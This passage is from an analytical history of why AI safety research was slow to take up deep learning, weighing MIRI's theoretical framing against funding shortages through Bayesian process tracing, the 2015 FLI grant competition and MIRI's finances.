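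MIRI's framing also helped to bring in that money. Open Philanthropy traces its understanding of AI risk partly to informal discussions between GiveWell and MIRI, which took place partly because many people in GiveWell's audience were interested in MIRI. If nobody had argued that a utility-maximising AI might be catastrophic, the field might have had no rival view to overcome, but also much less money and fewer people who cared. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem or fear being associated with it. That would have worsened the shortage of skilled people, though nobody seems to have counted the researchers who stayed away for this reason.

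### Whether scarcity shaped the framing

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how a lack of options can change what people want in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if people come to want only what they can have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. This differs from deliberately making the best of a situation, and also from learning. Someone who has tasted the grapes and disliked them will still dislike them when they are within reach, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option returns.

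A safety group that could hire mathematicians but not machine-learning engineers would resemble the fox if its members came to regard experiments on neural networks as shallow. Evidence for this would be a change in their opinions soon after they gained engineers and hardware, with no new argument or discovery to explain it. If they later lost both, their old opinions should return. Researchers who had always had both should have been less likely to hold those opinions. What a poor group says it would do with more money is weak evidence, because people whose preferences have adapted will sincerely ask for more of the same. Soares's plan for prizes fits both explanations.

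The 2013 conversation is the closest to direct evidence. Steinhardt had thought researchers would have to overcome the Löbian obstacle, the problem about agents that trust their successors' proofs, before they could build safe AI. Yudkowsky explained that it might never arise in practice, and that MIRI cared about it because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on" and such problems were extremely hard to find. Muehlhauser also said that technical research attracted very able thinkers more easily than strategy research did, and gave MIRI more traction with academics. The available people therefore influenced MIRI's choice of problems. But Yudkowsky openly explained this as a deliberate decision, so it isn't an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. The decision also concerned where to start on self-modification, which Yudkowsky already considered important for other reasons.

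MIRI's machine-learning agenda of May 2016 suggests that new staff could change a group's outlook. Jessica Taylor led the work and, according to Open Philanthropy, was the only person at MIRI with hands-on machine-learning experience. Soares described the agenda as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives. MIRI thus took up work on machine learning after hiring someone with the skills, and before Open Philanthropy's first grant. But Taylor may have held these views before joining, and MIRI may have been willing to hire someone who held them because its other members were already changing their minds.

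MIRI's framing can hardly have begun as a way of coping with being unable to afford deep learning, because MIRI was writing about the alignment problem in depth by 2001, more than a decade before AlexNet. Scarcity could still have helped the framing survive after 2012. Steinhardt and Amodei, who worked at a university and did not depend on MIRI for colleagues or equipment, rejected much of the framing in 2013, which may be a sign of this. But they also had different training from Yudkowsky, and that could explain the disagreement even if scarcity played no part. Nobody appears to have recorded what the same safety researchers thought of neural networks before and after they gained the means to study them.

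## What each explanation predicts and how clues are weighed

Framing and the resource constraint could have caused the delay in four ways. Framing alone may have caused it, with the resource constraint making no difference, or the reverse. Each may have been enough by itself, in which case the field would have turned to deep learning just as late with only one of them. Or the delay may have required both, in which case removing either would have ended it.

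The claims "framing mattered" and "resources mattered" don't compete, since both can be true. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, consider such claims too vague to test, because nobody can say how probable a given piece of evidence would be if one of them were true. They discuss whether greed or grievance motivates rebellion, and replace that question with four more definite explanations: greed is the main motive, grievance is the main motive, each independently adds to the chance of rebellion, or greedy leaders succeed only where their followers are aggrieved. The last two involve both motives, but no two of the four can be true together.

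The four hypotheses about the turn are exclusive in the same way, and each makes a different pair of predictions:

| Hypothesis | Money arrives, framing stays | Framing changes, money stays short |
|---|---|---|
| Framing alone | Work does not turn | Work turns |
| Resources alone | Work turns | Work does not turn |
| Either enough | Work does not turn | Work does not turn |
| Only both together | Work turns | Work turns |

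If framing alone caused the delay, a group with new money would hire more logicians, while a poor group that changed its mind would find a way to run small experiments. If resources alone caused it, researchers already wanted to run experiments, or would have been happy to, and would start once they could pay for them. If either was enough to cause the delay, a group with new money would produce more theorems, and a group that changed its mind would want experiments it couldn't run. If the delay required both, a group that overcame one obstacle could work around the other.

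These predictions hold only if one thing changes at a time. A donor who pays only for machine-learning research supplies money and a new direction together. When MIRI hired Jessica Taylor, it gained a different outlook and hands-on machine-learning experience at once. The predictions also need a time frame, because recruiting engineers takes months and experiments take longer. If a group has published nothing on neural networks six months after a grant, it is too early to conclude that the money made no difference.

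### Hoops, smoking guns and likelihood ratios

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single cases. They look within the case for evidence about the order of events, people's motives and the steps between cause and effect. Humphreys and Jacobs give an example in *Causal models for qualitative and mixed methods inference*. Suppose inequality leads to democracy by mobilising the population. If an unequal country became democratic without any mobilisation, inequality was probably not the reason. Similarly, if a lack of money delayed the turn by blocking experiments, somebody should have wanted to run them.

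The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several tests of this kind. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, "resources alone" would fail a hoop test if a group had idle hardware and skilled engineers for years and still ran no experiments on neural networks. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing does little to weaken it. A letter from 2013 cancelling a planned experiment because the group could not pay an engineer would be a smoking gun for the resource explanation. The absence of such a letter would mean little, since people rarely write down experiments they never seriously planned.

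In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) developed a way to combine clues from within a case with data on many cases. In their supplement, they restate Van Evera's tests as probabilities. In a strict hoop test, the evidence is certain to appear if the hypothesis is true, so its absence refutes the hypothesis. In a strict smoking-gun test, the evidence cannot appear if the hypothesis is false. Real evidence is rarely this conclusive, so its effect usually depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose a clue has a 90% chance of appearing if a hypothesis is true and a 50% chance if it is false, and the clue fails to appear. Someone who thought the hypothesis 60% likely should now think it 23% likely, but someone who thought it 95% likely should still think it 79% likely.

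Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the named tests altogether, because evidence supports a hypothesis by degrees. They ask how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a specific rival. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Their main example is a 2005 reform in which Chile's right-wing opposition agreed to abolish a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the president had publicly challenged the opposition to act on its own complaints about inequality. One rival explanation is that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, because fewer of their assets qualified for the subsidy. Informants said the right had blocked the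 same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under the one about institutions, because the institutions had not changed in the meantime. They judged it only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under the one about assets, so it did little to decide between those two.

### A worked example

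The same thing happens with the late turn. In the invented example below, all four hypotheses start at 25%. An observer then learns that a group received money but didn't turn to deep learning, and later that a group changed its framing but didn't turn either.

| Hypothesis | Start | Probability of money clue | After money clue | Probability of framing clue | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
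| Framing alone | 25% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.2 | 16% |
| Resources alone | 25% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Either enough | 25% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.8 | 64% |
| Only both together | 25% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.2 | 4% |

Updating on the money clue means multiplying each starting percentage by the probability of the clue in that case. This gives 20, 5, 20 and 5, which add up to 50, and dividing each by that total gives 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the framing clue gives 8, 8, 32 and 2, which add up to 50, so the final figures are 16%, 16%, 64% and 4%.

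The money clue favours "framing alone" over "resources alone" by a ratio of four, but its ratio between "framing alone" and "either enough" is exactly one, so it can't distinguish those two. If a group grows rich and keeps proving theorems, that is no reason to think framing was its only obstacle. The group may also have lacked something else, such as willing specialists, that would have stopped it even if it had changed its mind. Only the framing clue separates "framing alone" from "either enough".

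The 64% depends heavily on the invented numbers. With 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.8 and 0.2, "either enough" ends at 36%. Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can give vague judgements a false precision, and suggest treating evidence as decisive only at a ratio of roughly 1,000. Five independent clues, each with a ratio of four, would reach that. They think the numbers are more useful for locating a disagreement. Two historians who reach different verdicts on the turn can check whether they started from different beliefs or disagree about how probable a particular clue was.

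The result also assumes that one of the four hypotheses is true. A fifth possibility is that doubt about deep learning caused the delay, and neither framing nor resources mattered. Under that hypothesis, as under "either enough", the work would not turn to deep learning after either change. If all five start at 20% and each clue has a probability of 0.8 under the fifth, "either enough" and "doubt about deep learning" both end at 39%.

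Telling those two apart requires seeing what happens when both obstacles are gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a similar problem in genetics. When an organism has a backup gene, switching off the main gene changes nothing because the backup takes over, so geneticists keep the backup switched off and then vary the main gene. The equivalent here is a group that already has money and staff and then changes its framing. Its work should then turn to deep learning if either obstacle alone was enough to prevent the turn. If doubt about deep learning was the real cause, the work should not turn until that doubt goes too.

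### When two clues are really one

The calculation multiplied the probabilities of the two clues, which assumes that the clues are independent. That assumption is often wrong when the clues are people's statements. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this source stated X" rather than as X itself, because the source may have a reason to say X even if it is false. In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and the former president both credited the president's challenge. Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence because the two speakers had probably discussed the reform and come to share a view of it.

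Suppose that both clues in the worked example come from one researcher, who likes to portray colleagues as people who can't be swayed by money or fashion. Having told the story about money, this researcher is fairly likely to tell the one about framing too, whatever the truth. The probability of the second story, given the first, might then be 0.6 instead of 0.2 under "framing alone" and "only both together", and 0.9 instead of 0.8 under the other two. The final probability of "either enough" would then be 48% instead of 64%.

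Counting a repeated story as new evidence is worse. If the researcher tells the money story again in a second interview and the observer counts it twice, the odds of "framing alone" against "resources alone" rise from 4:1 to 16:1, although the observer has learned nothing new.

Accounts from different people may not be independent either. Fairfield and Charman point out that an informant may have got a story from a newspaper article, which the investigator later finds and mistakes for confirmation. AI safety was a very small field in 2014, and its members read one another's blog posts, so several matching recollections may all come from a single post.

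### Whether framing can be a cause

All of this assumes that framing is the kind of thing that can have effects. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland reported the motto "no causation without manipulation", which he had coined with Don Rubin. Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation* that, under this motto, an analyst who claims that X causes Y must be able to name a change to X that somebody could at least hypothetically make. Money easily meets this requirement, because a donor can write a cheque. It is much less clear what it would mean to change a group's framing and leave everything else about the group the same.

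The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, accepts the link between causes and possible changes but does not require anyone to be able to make the change. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although any object massive enough to shift the moon might also pull on the sea directly. The claim still makes sense because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different. Woodward's view also allows the claim about framing to be meaningful, but we have no comparable theory of research groups, so any estimate of the effect has to come from groups or people who changed their minds.

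Vagueness is a more serious problem than impracticality. Holland's example was the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, Woodward notes that this could be a claim about changing an applicant's sex, changing what the employer believes about it, or reforming the laws and customs that allow biased hiring. These changes would probably have different results, so Woodward would state each claim separately. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* describes a similar problem with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, whose Quaker background gave him an unusual incentive to study Einstein's theory during the First World War. "If Eddington had not been a Quaker" could mean that he had another religion or that he had lost his faith in humanity, and these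 lead to very different histories.

"If MIRI had not had its framing" is just as unclear, because people who blame framing may have at least three things in mind:

- **Beliefs about AI.** Researchers expected advanced AI to be a utility maximiser. Somebody who gave up this belief but still preferred proofs might start proving theorems about neural networks, which needs no hardware.
- **Taste in methods.** They preferred mathematics to experiments. Somebody who lost this preference but kept the picture of a utility-maximising agent could move to deep reinforcement learning.
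- **Beliefs about timing.** They expected theory to have time to mature before advanced AI arrived. Somebody who came to expect it within ten years, from neural networks, might turn at once without changing either of the other two views.

A historian who reports that a group's framing changed has to say whether its beliefs about AI or its taste in methods changed, because this affects how the clue is weighed. Suppose taste in methods caused the delay, but only beliefs about AI changed. That obstacle would remain, so the work should not turn to deep learning under any of the four hypotheses. If the framing clue has a probability of 0.8 under each, the percentages stay at 40, 10, 40 and 10.

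Beliefs about timing cause the most confusion, because they overlap with doubt about deep learning. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 could have convinced a researcher that neural networks would soon matter a lot, without making them doubt the picture of AI as a utility-maximising agent. If that researcher then turned to deep learning, the case supports the framing explanation only if timing counts as part of framing. Otherwise it supports the fifth hypothesis. It seems better to keep timing separate, since a donor would need different arguments to change people's forecasts than to change their picture of AI.

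### Histories that did not happen

Each hypothesis is partly a claim about what would have happened without one obstacle, and many historians distrust such claims. Onion writes in *what if historians started taking the what if seriously* that one reason is that historians judge each other by their use of sources, and events that never happened have none. Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, went further in *Altered Pasts* and treated all counterfactual history as a form of wishful thinking.

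Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, answers that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals, because saying that something made a difference means that things would have gone differently without it. Radick's best example comes from Evans, who wrote elsewhere that Nazi ideology could not have developed as it did without the language of social Darwinism. *The normative turn* makes the same general point and adds that economic historians accept it more readily than historians of science do.

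Even if we accept that counterfactuals are unavoidable, we still have to choose between them. Radick's own example is the English biologist W. F. R. Weldon, who attacked Gregor Mendel's account of inheritance in the early 1900s. Mendel had sorted peas into green and yellow. Weldon collected peas from commercial breeders, found a continuous range of shades between the two, and argued that the effect of any inherited factor depends on the other factors and the surroundings. He died suddenly in 1906, leaving a book on inheritance unfinished. Radick asks whether biology might now have a science of inheritance centred on context, and as successful as today's, if Weldon had lived to publish the book.

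In *Darwin Deleted*, the historian Peter Bowler imagines a storm washing Charles Darwin off the *Beagle* in 1832. As Kohn summarises the argument in *The Evolution of a Theory*, informed opinion would still have accepted evolution by 1900, but without recognising natural selection as its mechanism. Much of the outcome is the same in Bowler's history, though it comes about differently. The late turn resembles this case more than Weldon's. Few people would argue that safety researchers could have ignored neural networks for ever once the most capable AI systems were built on them, so the dispute is about how many years earlier they might have started.

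Even a modest counterfactual needs reasons to think the alternative was possible. *Genuine Possibilities in the Scientific Past and How to Spot Them* (2008) examines alternative histories of physics, including one in which David Bohm's version of quantum theory prevailed, and finds those reasons weaker than they might appear. The same doubt applies to imagining a safety field with ten million dollars in 2013, because one must also explain which deep learning researchers would have taken the money.

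The most reliable counterfactuals about the turn are therefore small ones. For example, whether MIRI would have run a neural network experiment by 2015 with twice its budget concerns one group over two or three years, and historians can compare it with what real groups did when their budgets doubled. Radick can't test his counterfactual about Weldon's biology this way, because it concerns the whole twentieth century and there is no comparable real case.

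## The 2015 open grant competition as a natural experiment

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, nearly six times what AI Impacts estimates the whole safety field had spent in 2014. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the gift to hold an open competition for researchers at universities and non-profits. If a shortage of money was all that kept people from studying the safety of neural networks, many of the winners should have proposed to study it. Of the 37 winning projects, two were about deep learning and a third used a neural network modelled on the brain.

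### What makes a natural experiment convincing

In a natural experiment, an event changes one cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers also need a comparison group that the event did not affect, since the outcome might have changed anyway, and some reason to believe that the event affected the outcome only through that cause.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, used the early deaths of leading scientists to test whether eminent people keep newcomers out of their fields. They started with 12,935 elite American life scientists, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm compared keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers similar to each dead scientist's recent work, which gave 3,076 small subfields. The economists matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist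 had lived, and in essence calculated

effect of a death = change where the scientist died − change where the scientist lived.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as the growth of science as a whole. The two groups had also followed similar paths before the deaths, so they would probably have continued to do so if the deaths had not happened.

After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The growth came mainly from outsiders who had published little in the subfield before, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

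Azoulay and colleagues then asked how the stars had kept outsiders away, which is close to the question about framing and resources. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. Few could have blocked rivals directly, so the economists concluded that outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. However, newcomers also seemed rarer where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. The economists treat these findings only as correlations because, unlike the early deaths, collaborators' places on panels were not due to chance. Even a very good natural experiment may therefore measure an effect well without showing how it came about.

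Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis studied a sudden fall in the cost of research. In 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its games console, and hackers soon turned it into a cheap research tool. Furman and Teodoridis found researchers then produced more ideas and took up topics further from their earlier work, especially if they were new to motion sensing. Microsoft had built the sensor for gamers, so researchers' plans did not cause the fall in cost.

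In "The Elasticity of Science", Kyle Myers used NIH calls for research on specified topics to estimate what it costs to change a scientist's direction, and found that even a small change requires substantial funding. If AI researchers are similar, a modest grant will mostly attract people whose work already fits it.

### How the competition worked

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Musk said he made the gift because he saw so many leading AI researchers taking safety seriously. FLI asked for short proposals by 1 March and invited the best applicants to submit full ones, of up to 15 pages for a research project, by 17 May. Expert reviewers and a panel would choose the winners. FLI planned to award about $6 million in this round. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual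 Report* (2016) states that applicants requested a total of $105 million.

Open Philanthropy read the first-round proposals, decided that good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. In July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. (FLI's later figures are $7.1 million and $6.5 million.) Of the roughly $7 million, $1.5 million was for a policy research centre led by Nick Bostrom and about $450,000 for conferences and teaching. That left about $5 million for 32 research projects, or a little under $160,000 each.

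The gift resembles a natural experiment in one important way, because most of the winners had done nothing to bring it about and its timing did not depend on whether they were ready to study neural networks. But FLI did not hand out the money at random, and nobody seems to have tracked a comparable group of researchers who received none. The gift also arrived amid the wave of interest that followed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which may have spread the picture of AI as a utility-maximising agent at the same time.

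### What the winners proposed

FLI published a summary of every winning project and technical abstracts for most of them, so we can count how many concerned deep learning. The count below includes a project if the team said it would study or use deep neural networks. It excludes projects that mention them only in passing, such as Daniel Weld's. His abstract refers to programs that play Atari games, a well-known success of deep networks, but he proposed to give planning systems an understanding of harm. Of the 37 projects, 12 concern policy, law, economics, forecasting, codes of ethics or education, and the other 25 are technical.

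| What the project studies or uses | Number of projects | Share of all 37 | Share of the 25 technical projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 2 | 5% | 8% |
| Neural networks of any kind | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| Any system that learns from data or experience | at least 13 | at least 35% | at least 52% |

Fuxin Li of Oregon State University had the clearest deep learning project. *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (Kumar, 2016) gives the award as $121,642. Li wanted to predict when a network that recognises objects would be wrong, so that a robot could avoid acting on a doubtful prediction. Li planned to estimate how far a new image lay from the region of data where the trained network works well. By 2017, Li's team was studying the accuracy of networks under adversarial conditions (Future of Life Institute, *Making Deep Learning More Robust*, 2017). The other deep learning project, Kaj Sotala's, would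 test whether deep networks could learn moral concepts the way people do. The third project in the table, Seth Herd's, used a neural network model of human motivation to examine whether a system's goals drift as it learns.

Money alone produced little safety research on deep learning, even among academics with no connection to MIRI. Alex Aiken proposed computer-checked proofs that certain algorithms for reasoning with probabilities are correct. André Platzer wanted to extend a verification tool that had helped check a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Manuela Veloso planned to build robots that explain their actions. MIRI's framing probably didn't keep these researchers away from neural networks, since they had their own specialisms.

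Two other summaries suggest further reasons. Bas Steunebrink criticised the use of proofs to keep self-modifying machines safe, partly because of problems with Löb's theorem, and proposed testing such machines as they gained experience. Steunebrink had rejected the preference for proofs and won a grant, but still did not propose to use neural networks. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who planned to model which safety projects deserved priority, did not expect superintelligent systems to have the same architectures as the AI of the time. This view is closer to doubt about deep learning than to a belief in utility-maximising agents. Links to MIRI did not rule out an interest in neural networks either, since Sotala had co-written a report for MIRI in 2013.

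Two or three projects may not be a low number. If deep learning had been as common among the 25 technical projects as in the titles of 2015 papers at CVPR, the computer vision conference, we would expect between three and four deep learning projects. At that rate, chance would produce two or fewer about 28% of the time, so the winners may not have lagged behind AI researchers in general. But if many researchers had been waiting for money to study the safety of neural networks, deep learning's share should have been well above the usual rate, and it was not.

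The projects' publications show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists 43 papers, and no title mentions deep learning or neural networks. MIRI's papers on the list include its work on logical induction and a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power. Some of the other papers may have used neural networks without naming them in the title. The list is also a selection, and it stops at about the end of 2016, when many of the grants had up to two years left.

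### Why the count may mislead

FLI's call for proposals may have put deep learning researchers off. It invited work on verification, validity, security and control, gave priority to AI that might greatly surpass current systems, and excluded research aimed at making AI more capable. FLI also wanted to support work that would otherwise go unfunded, and wrote that good candidates for its grants would generally not be good candidates for government agencies or corporate research. By 2015 companies were investing heavily in deep learning, so someone who wanted to make neural networks more reliable could reasonably have concluded that the competition was not meant for them.

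The call came with a list of research priorities, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The term "deep learning" does not appear in the published text, and neural networks come up only once, in a passage on verification. Much of the long-term part follows MIRI's agenda, with sections on agents that resist being switched off and on reasoning under logical uncertainty. Russell and colleagues also asked how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to new situations, and they invited experiments on this. The question applies naturally to deep networks, so an applicant could have proposed work on them, but nothing in the list suggested that FLI especially wanted it.

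The competition therefore mostly shows what happens when money arrives but the framing stays the same. The result counts against "resources alone" and "only both together", but it cannot distinguish between the other explanations, including doubt about deep learning.

The panel's taste is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. But judgements of quality depend on what reviewers consider a good problem, and some applicants were concerned about who was on the panel.

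A more serious problem is that the grants were small. The call advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but finalists learned that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many of the projects lasted three years, with an average budget of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) notes that this is less than a single graduate student would usually cost. It is also a fifth of AI Impacts' rough figure for a safety researcher at a technology company. Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reports that a grant of $49,310 would pay one part-time researcher for about another year. FLI also capped universities' overhead charges at 15%, which some applicants were unsure how to negotiate.

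Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets had affected the choice of topics. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the two rounds, and it thought this might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. It never discussed the withdrawals with the applicants, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, the small number of deep learning projects is partly evidence for the resource explanation, because researchers with the scarcest skills had better offers elsewhere and those who stayed in the competition were those for whom a small grant was worth a long application.

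Still, the work was possible on a small grant. Li received $121,642 for a deep learning project, and Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 for research on machine-learning systems that detect their own failures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. In 2015, a graduate student with a couple of graphics cards could do useful experiments. The grants were probably large enough for someone who already worked on neural networks, but too small to persuade a specialist in another area to start.

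The rejected proposals would help to settle this, but they are confidential, and the published abstracts don't show how many applicants proposed work on deep networks. If 40 of the 300 had, their success rate would have been 5%, compared with 13% for everyone else. That would mean plenty of researchers were willing to do the work and the reviewers turned most of them down. If only 10 had, their success rate would have been 20%, compared with 12% for the rest, which would mean there was a shortage of applicants.

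Open Philanthropy also became more worried that researchers would label a project safety research and then do what they would have done anyway. One of the 43 listed papers, on machines that improve themselves, dates from 2013, two years before the grants. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and the funder thought they would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects regardless. If many winners just continued their previous work, the abstracts mainly reflect their interests before the grants. That would fit Myers's finding that scientists are expensive to redirect, but we could infer little from it about what a larger sum would have achieved.

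Given these caveats, the result is perhaps twice as likely if framing alone caused the delay as if resources alone did. The ratio would be higher only if the grants had been large enough to hire engineers, or if there were evidence that deep learning researchers had not wanted to apply.

The count also leaves out indirect effects. Grant money supported a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference in June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems* appeared. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote that paper, helped organise the workshop, and participants discussed making classifiers robust to adversarial attacks. Paul Christiano won a grant for a project whose summary does not mention neural networks, but two years later he was training them from human preferences. FLI's money may therefore have helped bring about the turn by introducing people to one another and making the subject respectable,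 even though few of the projects were about deep learning.

### Projects near the funding line

Researchers often improve on a comparison of winners and losers by looking only at applicants close to the cut-off. Proposals that reviewers ranked just above and just below it are probably of similar quality, so any later difference between the applicants is more likely to come from the money.

Open Philanthropy identified about eight projects that had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. These projects show what the additional money funded, but not what would have happened without it, because all eight received grants. Some might have received grants anyway if FLI had cut others to make room.

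The funder did not name the eight projects, so nobody can classify them by topic from its account. Their names would not help much, because only two of the 37 projects were on deep learning, and a random group of eight would have a 61% chance of including neither. The comparison needs the proposals that remained unfunded after the extra money, and a record of what the applicants did next. If those who had proposed work on neural networks did it anyway, a lack of money had not been stopping them.

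The other comparison involves Dario Amodei, who reviewed proposals as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and 10 did. Open Philanthropy believed that those 10 would not have advanced without his support. Four of them won grants and the panel rejected four. The other two either failed as well or had already withdrawn.

This is closer to a test of framing than of money, because Amodei's outlook differed from MIRI's and gave some proposals a second-round chance they would not otherwise have had. If the 10 included an unusual number on neural networks, that would suggest that the other first-round reviewers had been holding such work back. Comparing the four winners with the four that the panel rejected would also be useful, since the same reviewer had liked them all. But eight is a very small number, the panel presumably had reasons for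 its choices, and the funder did not name these proposals either. The funder did count the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped, but the panel's endorsement does not show that the projects were a better use of the money than those they displaced.

Daniel Dewey, one of the two people whose views the 2017 review reports, had helped FLI run the competition and co-written its research priorities. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Dewey also thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they probably would not have happened without the competition. Dewey had not examined the projects in depth, so had little confidence in these judgements.

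### The 2022 awards for deep learning

In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran its own competition, this time specifically for projects that worked with deep learning systems and could help with AI alignment. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) originally listed a total of $14,459,002. An update in March 2024 changed the total to $15,700,072 and slightly changed the list of recipients. The 23 people on the later list mostly work at universities, and their topics include interpreting what happens inside networks, improving the use of human feedback, and making AI systems truthful. If they received the whole sum, the average award was about $680,000, more than four times the average for a research project in 2015.

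Every project on the list involves deep learning because the funder would not have paid for anything else. The list shows that a donor who specifies the method and offers enough money can find academics to do the work. It cannot show whether the specification or the money mattered more, since both had changed since 2015. Deep learning had also become the normal way to do AI research by 2022, so a call without that condition might have attracted many of the same people.

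To separate the effects of framing and resources, we would need to know how researchers in 2015 would have responded to large grants with FLI's wording, and to small grants reserved for neural networks, but nobody ran either competition. The closest we have to a direct comparison is one researcher, Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who won awards in 2015 and 2022. In 2015 Wellman proposed to simulate how automated traders could destabilise financial markets. The 2022 award was for measuring and forecasting risks. It came from a funder that required work on deep learning, after seven years in which the technology had improved enormously.

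## What MIRI did before and after its income rose

Most of the 2015 grants were too small to pay for one engineer, but by 2017 MIRI could afford several. Its income rose from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million in 2017 and stayed above $4.7 million a year through 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the largest grant of 2017, $3.75 million over three years, was for general support, so MIRI could choose which research to spend it on. If a lack of money had kept MIRI from working on neural networks, it should then have run some experiments on them.

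Simply comparing MIRI's work before and after its income rose would attribute every change to the money, including those that were coming anyway. Between early 2017 and late 2018, MIRI also revised its forecasts, lost two researchers and stopped publishing most of its results, so the order of events matters as much as the amounts of money.

### When the money came and when MIRI spent it

The financial figures below are in millions of dollars and come from MIRI's tax filings, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The staff changes come from MIRI's announcements. A dash marks a year without a count.

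| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 2 join |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 4 join |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | – |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | at least 6 join, at least 2 leave |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 3 join |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | about 5 join |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | some leave |
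| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | – |

MIRI saved 64% of its 2017 income, so the new money could not have had much effect on research before 2018. From 2018, spending grew faster than planned. MIRI's filings show that it spent $3.66 million in 2018, compared with the roughly $2.8 million it had expected, and $6.05 million in 2019, compared with a later estimate of $4.8 million. In December 2017 it set a goal of adding about ten research staff within two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was about to join, bringing the team to 20.

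A smaller rise came in 2015, when spending grew by 74%. Soares (2015) reported that the summer fundraiser had brought in $631,957, more than any before it. The Future of Life Institute's competition added $250,000 over three years, according to MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015). MIRI moved towards machine learning after this rise, but away from it after the larger one.

### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

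Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, three of the four researchers who joined MIRI in 2015, wrote its 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. By October 2016, half the research team had started work on the agenda, according to *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016). Malo Bourgon, who ran MIRI's operations, said at the time that two recruits had signed up to work on agent foundations and that the next couple would ideally work on machine learning.

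Money made these hires possible, but a change in researchers' views prompted the agenda. Taylor (2017), in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, traces it to about March 2016, when Taylor concluded that safety researchers should think more about machine learning and some colleagues came to expect advanced AI sooner. In the discussion under *MIRI update and fundraising case*, from the same year, a MIRI researcher explained that the agenda was for a pessimistic scenario, with little time left and AI not much more principled than deep learning. MIRI still preferred theoretical work.

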